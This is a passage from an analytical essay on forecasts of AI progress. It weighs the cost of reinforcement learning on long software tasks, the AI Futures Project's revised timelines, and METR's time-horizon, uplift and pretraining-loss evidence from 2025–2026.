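Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated a much lower cost. In the organization's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he guessed that a long episode of software engineering costs $0.10 to $1 and that a company might run 100 to 1,000 of them per task. Mechanize's 64 attempts in each of five runs make 320 episodes, which is within that range. At Greenblatt's prices, 320 episodes would cost $32 to $320 per task. Mechanize's figure is about 8 to 75 times higher.

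The difference therefore comes entirely from the cost of an episode. Greenblatt later explained that the prices AI companies charge customers could easily be three times what the compute costs them, which would bring Mechanize's $7.50 down to $2.50. He also expected companies to train on many smaller tasks, often without much reasoning. At $15 per million tokens, his range pays for roughly 7,000 to 67,000 tokens. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reports that versions of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 and 23,000 tokens on competition maths problems, so Greenblatt's range seems reasonable for an average over many kinds of task. Greenblatt agreed that the gap would be smaller for the hardest software tasks, which matter most for a superhuman coder.

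A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought Greenblatt's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100. In another comment, a reader asked whether an AI that replaces a month of work needs a training environment that lasts a month, and suggested that the cost would be "astronomical".

If token use grows in proportion to task length, Ord's guess of a million tokens for a 90-minute task implies roughly 107 million for a 160-hour task. The table assumes 320 episodes throughout and uses Mechanize's price, except for Greenblatt's estimate, which uses his own cost per episode.

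| Estimate | Tokens per episode | Cost per episode | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 7,000–67,000 | $0.10–$1 | $32–$320 |
| Mechanize, August 2025 | 100,000 | $1.50 | $480 |
| Mechanize, forecast for 2026 | 500,000 | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| Extrapolation to 160 hours | 107 million | $1,600 | $512,000 |

Greenblatt put OpenAI's total spending in 2025 at perhaps $30 billion. At 2025 prices, training on 100,000 tasks with half-million-token episodes would cost $2,400 per task, or $240 million in total, less than 1% of that spending. With month-long episodes, the same number of tasks would cost $512,000 each, or $51 billion in total, which is more than OpenAI's entire estimated spending for the year.

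Token prices also exclude the cost of the computers that run the software an agent is working on. Graviet, Pesut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of running such software and noted that small savings on each episode add up over a training run. For a month-long project with slow tests or experiments, these computers could add significantly to the cost.

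Greenblatt argued that better environments would be an important source of progress but wouldn't speed it up beyond the existing trend, because earlier improvements in environments had already helped produce that trend. If the trend continued, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long, easily checked tasks in about three years, around 2028. He guessed that AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build good new environments mostly by itself, which he also expected in about three years. In AI 2027, Agent-3 is building environments this way in the first half of 2027.

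### Ord's argument about scaling

Mechanize and Greenblatt estimated the cost of training on one task, while Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale*, asked how much improvement a company gets when it spends more on reinforcement learning overall. His main evidence came from two charts of scores on AIME, a maths competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

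Scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line for training was half as steep. Matching the gain from k times as much thinking therefore takes about k² times as much training:

- 3 times the thinking is worth about 10 times the training.
- 100 times the thinking is worth about 10,000 times the training.

Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which raises the cost each time someone uses the model. The training itself had been cheap because companies started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% of the compute used for text prediction to 10%, the total training cost rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, as xAI's charts suggested they were for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that companies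 could perhaps make one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

If he is right, most of Kokotajlo's "few more orders of magnitude" of agency training had been used by late 2025. But the charts show results on short maths problems and don't show how quickly training lengthens the tasks a model can complete.

One commenter objected that if reinforcement learning were less efficient than text prediction by a constant factor, the curve would shift but its slope would stay the same. The slope would flatten only if efficiency kept falling as training continued. Progressively longer tasks could have that effect, because each grade would cover more and more tokens.

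Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning raises the best performance a model can reach, however long it thinks, and that customers will pay more for a model that can do longer tasks. Ord doubted that ordinary users, who pay around $1 a day, would pay much more than $10 a day, though he allowed that businesses might pay far more for uses such as coding. Consumers' budgets matter less in AI 2027, where OpenBrain uses its best coders for its own research. Ord also said his main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to progress, and that other factors could still speed it up. Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland seems to have published a full response to him.

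### How far falling costs help

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026, agreeing that harder tasks often need more steps and that reinforcement learning helps models use them. But it estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year as chips, algorithms and small models improve. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the total cost. Epoch also noted that OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, and cited research in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another.

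If the cost fell fivefold each year for two years, the $512,000 month-long task would cost about $20,000, and 100,000 such tasks would cost about $2 billion. A leading company could afford that in 2027.

Training costs would probably fall less, however. Some of the fall Epoch describes comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one. Distillation makes an existing ability cheaper to run, but the first company to train a model on month-long tasks has no stronger model to copy. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the time an episode spends waiting for an experiment to finish.

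The number of long tasks matters even more than the price. A single attempt at each of Kokotajlo's 100 million tasks of a million seconds would cost about $280 billion in total at 2025 prices, and $11 billion after the same 25-fold reduction. If a model needs 64 attempts at each task, the total at the reduced price is about $700 billion. If skills transfer well enough that 100,000 tasks suffice, the total for 64 attempts at each is under $1 billion.

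## How the authors rebuilt the model and what the 2026 evidence shows

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its April forecast with the AI Futures Model. The new model's first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland describes this milestone as similar to AI 2027's superhuman coder but somewhat weaker.

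### Effective compute instead of months

In the AI Futures Model, each doubling of the time horizon takes a certain amount of effective compute, rather than a certain number of months as in April's time-horizon method. How fast effective compute grows depends on how much hardware a company buys, how many researchers it has and how much AI speeds up their work. A slowdown in spending on chips therefore delays every later doubling.

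The horizon grows with the logarithm of effective compute, so it is easiest to count in factors of ten. If the first doubling needs k factors of ten, and each later one needs d times as many as the one before, then n doublings need

k × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) factors of ten

This is the formula used for April's curves, with effective compute in place of months. Growth is exponential when d is 1 and superexponential when d is below 1.

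One reader objected that no finite system can have an infinite time horizon. He thought ten years at 80% success would already be superhuman, since few engineers spend longer than that on actual software engineering in a whole career. In replies to readers of the December post, the AI Futures Project defended superexponential growth with a toy model. Suppose a person's work after t hours has quality h₀ + ht, and an AI's has quality a₀ + at. The AI starts ahead (a₀ is larger than h₀) but gains less from each extra hour (a is smaller than h). The person catches up after

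(a₀ − h₀) / (h − a) hours

and this is the AI's time horizon. Halving the gap between h and a doubles the horizon, and closing the gap makes it infinite, although the AI's abilities are still finite. The reader answered that extra time brings smaller and smaller gains. Kokotajlo agreed that both lines should bend, but said that the conclusion still held when they did. He also thought it reasonable to use an exponential trend with a lower required horizon, which the model allows.

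The toy model shows how a finished AI's horizon could grow very quickly, but it leaves out what a company must spend on training to raise *a* to the level of *h*.

### Where the cost of long tasks enters

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the model's inputs at length but mentions no separate term for the length of a training episode or the cost of reinforcement learning. Both are included in k and d.

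If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and the horizon's first doubling takes four months, effective compute grows 2.2-fold during that doubling. If d is 0.9, by analogy with April's superexponential curve, it grows 2.04-fold during the second doubling and only 1.9-fold during the third. From the third doubling onwards, a company would have to run fewer episodes at each new length or put a larger share of its compute into them, as on April's curve. Expecting the compute needed for training to rise in proportion to task length is therefore a reason to choose a value of d close to 1.

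The forecasters recognise part of this problem. The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Lifland pointed out that the model implicitly treats data as improving in proportion to algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if companies can't fully rely on synthetic data. They probably can't for month-long projects, because checking a synthetic solution is so expensive.

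Another reader suggested a way to avoid long training episodes. METR tests AIs with fairly basic software around them. Better software could split a project into parts, check each part and save progress, so an AI might finish a long project without having trained on one that long. The AI Futures Project agreed that this could justify a somewhat lower required horizon, though it hadn't included the effect. The argument is weaker for projects that are hard to divide, where someone still has to judge whether the parts fit together.

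### Why the dates first moved later

The AI Futures Model initially gave dates three to five years later than the April model, mainly because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The new model calculates how much faster coding goes at each level of AI ability by combining the work of people and AI agents, while the April model interpolated the AI R&D progress multiplier between two estimates.

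As long as some of the work needs people, they limit how fast it goes. If AI did half of the coding instantly and engineers did the rest at their usual pace, coding would go only twice as fast. Research as a whole would speed up by less, because it also depends on experiments. So the delay came from a weaker feedback loop, not from a higher estimate of the cost of training on long tasks.

### The first revision of 2026

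By early 2026, the dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to METR's newer data, from which both concluded that the horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo shortened his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

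Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon grows exponentially with his new doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland required about 125 years in the December model.

Some of the evidence came from outside the benchmark. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

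In February, METR's Thomas Kwa described a simpler version of the AI Futures Model with only eight parameters. It predicted 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. That is later than Kokotajlo's 2028, but the dates aren't directly comparable because Kwa's milestone covers much more than coding.

### METR runs short of hard tasks

METR updated its tasks and testing software in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model at that point, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Filan opens episode 47 of AXRP (2026), an interview with METR researcher David Rein, with this example.

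Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

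The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of the tasks. To find the length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails. It had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had estimated how long a person would take instead of timing anyone. The choice of statistical method therefore mattered more. In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR explains that correcting one mistake in its curve-fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

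The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person's time differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, that would shift the date when models reach any given horizon by almost five months.

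In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that AIs did worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked AIs to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

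This supports one of the critics' points, that AIs have improved most on tasks that a program can grade. But the grades can be misleading even on those tasks. METR found in March that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Training that relies on such tests gives good and bad work the same reward if both pass, and paying experts to tell them apart would make each episode more expensive.

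There may also be a large gap between METR's tasks and work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR horizons that Naam inferred from other benchmark scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on his inference. Lifland's 125-year requirement already allows for such a gap. If the ratio stays at 33, Kokotajlo's one year on METR's scale corresponds to about 60 hours of real work, and Lifland's 125 years to nearly four years.

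Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon shows that Anthropic could afford whatever training produced the model, but not that the training used 12-hour episodes. The model might have practised on many tasks of that length because episodes were cheap, or it might have learned mostly from shorter tasks and applied those skills to longer ones. Finding out would require knowing the length and number of the training episodes.

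### Coding uplift and revenue

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two ways of forecasting an automated coder that don't use time horizons. They were unsure what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their favourite replacement was coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI help. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated the uplift minus one.

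Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model is more complicated, but its authors say this version gives similar results.

The inputs are quite uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters thought employees probably overestimated the benefit, and they adjusted for that and for one unusually strong model. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

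The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring, though the forecasters acknowledged they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

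Uplift is more relevant to the forecast than a time horizon because it measures help with real work. However, it is no better for isolating training cost, since extrapolating either measure means assuming that companies can keep paying for the necessary training.

### The November forecast

In November, the forecasters focused on a more demanding milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

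| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the increase. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports these figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than AI 2027 forecast.

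Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave such a speedup a probability below 4%. The model therefore seems to have underestimated how much AI helps before it fully automates coding. Its low estimate of that help was the main reason for its later dates.

The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That median comes from a small and unusual part of the original distribution, and it moves later when the simulations must also match a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026. When the forecasters extended the recent trend in a straight line, with no further acceleration, they got July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. When they extrapolated from how much staff said AI helped them, they got mid-2028.

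Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the speedup came from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation, that Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on ECI had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

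METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain Anthropic's speedup. That doesn't fully rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can use much more compute for reinforcement learning by moving it from other kinds of training. If Anthropic did this, Ord's argument about scaling suggests the speedup will fade.

Epoch AI also found a sign that the earlier gains were uneven. Progress had accelerated on other measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggested that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that kind of work. If so, the skills carried over less widely than Kokotajlo's premise requires, although a single benchmark is weak evidence.

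### Faster progress in text prediction

Later in November, OpenAI released data on the other main stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well the company's models predict unseen text before any reinforcement learning. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

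Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed loss figures for 13 models, measured on part of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The flat part of the curve is more informative about reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Progress at OpenAI in that period must have come almost entirely from later training and longer reasoning. In Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), for example, GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning was therefore cheap enough to produce large gains when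 training tasks lasted minutes or hours, but training on month-long tasks could still be much more expensive.

The loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the steep part of the curve isn't evidence that long episodes have become cheap. Better pretraining could still indirectly reduce the cost of training on them. If it raised a model's success rate on a hard task from 1% to 5%, the share of 64-attempt groups where every attempt fails would drop from 53% to about 4%. The company would pay the same for each episode but get far more useful training from its budget.

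It isn't clear how long the faster fall in loss will continue. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the gain would be largely one-time. Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

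Training after pretraining also still matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, ECI scores rose about 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% interval 35–75%). Better reinforcement learning probably explains part of this rise, and larger reinforcement learning budgets might also contribute. Ivanov wasn't sure that the result applied to the leading companies' private models.

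ECI shows no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. The reason may be that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a hypothesis that METR suggested on 5 December and that Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes. If METR is right, better text prediction may not be enough for month-long projects, because a model also has to make good use of very long output of its own. Companies might be able to teach that with short episodes, but the most direct way is to pay for long ones.
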